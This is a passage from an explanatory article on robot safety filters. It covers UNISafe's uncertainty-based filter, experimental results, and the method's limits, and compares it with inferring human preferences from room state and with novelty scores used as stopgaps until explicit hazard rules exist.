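A filter that relies on a world model's predictions works badly when those predictions are wrong. In one example, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden area. The world model predicted that a car driving into the area would jump to a safe place, so the filter did not detect the danger.

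Seo and colleagues therefore trained five or ten small networks to predict the next state and measured their disagreement, u. If all the networks predict that a block could fall either way, they agree and u stays low. If they make different confident predictions, u is high because the training data haven't settled what will happen. The new margin is

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is now the disagreement threshold and κ is a positive constant. Suppose that κ is 1 and ε is 0.5, and the robot can pull a block from a tower in two ways. Pulling it straight has a failure margin of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.2, so the new margin is 0.3. Pulling it sideways has a better failure margin, 0.8, but a disagreement of 0.9, which lowers the new margin to −0.4. The filter treats the sideways pull as a failure and permits the straight one, whereas the novelty rule in the shield would have stopped both.

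Seo and colleagues tested the filter 1,000 times on a simulated arm that had to remove the middle block from a stack of three.

| What the filter avoids | Succeeds safely | Fails | Runs out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar outcomes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter trained only to detect novelty did about as well as the one trained only on labelled failures, and the filter that combined both did best. The novelty-only filter learned from 1,500 successful runs, half as much data as the others, so the comparison is somewhat biased against it. The extra safety made more runs time out.

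In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 movement sequences that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% with the version that avoided only known failures. This is strong evidence that a robot can avoid accidents by refusing to act when it can't predict the result.

The benefit of novelty detection depends on gaps in the training data. In the car simulation, the researchers varied how many runs included random driving, some of which ended in failure. With no such runs, the filter for known failures had a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe had 84%. With 500 such runs, both reached 97%, so the novelty term did not improve accuracy once the robot had enough labelled examples of the danger.

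### Where caution runs out

UNISafe's statistical guarantee applies only to familiar runs and doesn't cover dangerous ones. In the block task, there is at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of the moments in a new run from the same conditions will exceed the threshold. A three-minute household episode at ten frames a second could contain 90 false readings and still satisfy this guarantee. Seo and colleagues state that the filter as a whole can't guarantee zero failures. Their method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance, such as a toddler walking into the kitchen, appears while it works.

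As a partial remedy, they suggest that the robot halt and call a person if even the safest available action has an uncertain outcome. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when they changed the colour of the target block, but halted when the scene looked very different from its training data. This rule could spare a family many false alarms about harmless objects such as balloons, but it may miss a leaking battery, which may be just as predictable. If the world model correctly predicts that the battery will stay put while the arm passes, u will be low, and if nobody has labelled leaks as failures, ℓ will be positive.

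In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that, in the type of world model UNISafe uses, the disagreement score works for individual steps but not for errors that build up over long predictions. The predictions drift towards well-known states, where the networks agree again even though the real state is different. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and also plans for plausible errors in the predicted state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that measures its prediction errors while the robot works and plans for the worst outcome consistent with them. The filter improved safety in simulation and on real robots.

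Better predictions can't reveal a danger that the sensors don't register. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter without UNISafe's novelty term was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but succeeded every time with a thermal camera added.

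In another test, the arm tipped an opaque bottle full of rice. The training data included equal numbers of full and empty bottles. Before more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20%. UNISafe's disagreement score would probably not help here, because networks trained on both kinds of bottle could all make similarly uncertain predictions, and the score is designed to exclude that kind of uncertainty.

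Kim and colleagues offer a way to find such gaps before deployment, by estimating how much of the uncertainty about danger each sensor removes. For the wax, the colour camera removed about 22% and the thermal camera 80%. Judged by accuracy, the two cameras looked much closer, at 87% and 97%. But the calculation requires examples labelled "overheated", so a builder can use it only after naming the hazard.

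Inverse reward design therefore justifies caution in situations the designer didn't know about, and UNISafe justifies it in situations the robot can't predict reliably. Neither can determine that a leak is dangerous and jam isn't. UNISafe also wouldn't flag the medicine on the coffee table, because the robot can predict that scene accurately.

### Rules from how people arrange a room

People's homes contain evidence about what they want to avoid. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an intact vase in the middle of a room that someone has been walking through. If that person didn't mind breaking vases, the vase would probably be in pieces. A robot can therefore infer that it should walk around the vase, even if nobody has told it to.

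Their algorithm considers the possible histories τ that could have led to the room's current state s₀. For each possible set of preferences θ, it adds up the probability of those histories:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ)

The method searches for the preferences, θ, that make the current room most likely and combines them with the robot's written instructions. Shah and colleagues compared this with a robot that penalises any difference from the room's initial state, the closest of their alternatives to a novelty rule.

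| Simulated room | Robot that penalises any change | Robot that infers preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train moves around a track | Breaks the train to keep it in place | Leaves the train alone |
| Someone has been collecting apples | Does nothing | Collects apples |
| The train needs a new battery, but nobody says so | Lets it run down | Replaces the battery |
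| A vase stands far from the person's usual route | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The train's movement is an example of harmless change. Its position varied constantly but didn't help explain the person's behaviour, so the algorithm gave the position no weight, while still learning not to break the train. A novelty score has no comparable way to separate changes people care about from those they don't.

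The method's main weakness appears in the last room, where the person had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that they valued it. The robot did avoid the vase when it considered many possible starting points for the person, because some routes from those points would have passed it. The simulations also used small grids with known physics and hand-written features, including one for broken vases, so someone had already named the thing to protect.

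In the example home, this approach could produce a useful rule if the family always kept medicine on a high shelf. The robot might infer that "medicine belongs out of reach". That rule covers both the problem and the remedy, and a parent could read and correct it. But this family leaves medicine on the coffee table most evenings, so the robot could infer that they want it there and put it back after a parent moved it. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask about conflicts between inferred preferences and instructions. A builder should also require the robot to ask about any inferred rule that affects safety.

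Newer systems need less hand-written information. *OMAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label unfamiliar objects and their contents, and a language model to infer how a shelf is organised and where a new object belongs. It placed objects more coherently than simpler methods. It could plausibly put a new bottle of bleach with the other cleaning products, but that would be safe only if the family already stored those products safely.

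### Using a score until someone writes the rule

A novelty score works best as a stopgap that helps people find missing rules. After an alarm about the leaking battery, the robot could keep its arm away while a person or a separate danger check assessed the leak. The builder could then add a proposition for leaking objects, forbid the robot to touch them and require it to alert an adult. These rules would apply whenever the robot recognised a leak, whether or not the leak looked unfamiliar.

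Adding the rule may not require retraining the whole filter. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter that accepts new constraints while the robot is in use. It forbids states whose similarity to a specified state exceeds a calibrated threshold. Training a danger check on known hazards also helps, and *WAtcher* reports that this cut hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without reducing task success.

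The table shows where a score is worth using in the meantime.

| Unnamed hazard | Example | Is a novelty score a usable stopgap? | What must stand beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something unexpected near a repeated movement | A tangled cable in the arm's path | Yes | An automatic slowdown or stop, tested for cases where stopping is dangerous |
| An action with an unpredictable result | Pulling a plate from an unfamiliar stack | Yes, if the score judges the action as well as the scene | A safer alternative action, labelled examples of known failures, and a rule for halting |
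| A new object that is dangerous in itself | A leaking battery pack | Only to trigger a brief, automatic precaution | A danger check, and a person who can remove the object |
| A danger that grows slowly | A swelling battery | Only with reference data that stay fixed | Regular comparison with the original data |
| A familiar danger | Medicine on the coffee table | No | An explicit rule, and a review of ordinary scenes |
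| A danger that the sensors miss | A hot pan or bleach in a drinks bottle | No | Another sensor, a label, or a rule to assume the worst |
| A danger that depends on the instruction | Putting a lit candle beside the curtains | No, if it scores only the image | A danger check that considers the image and instruction together |
| Harm that comes after the robot has left | A knife left on a low table | No | A rule about where the robot may leave things |
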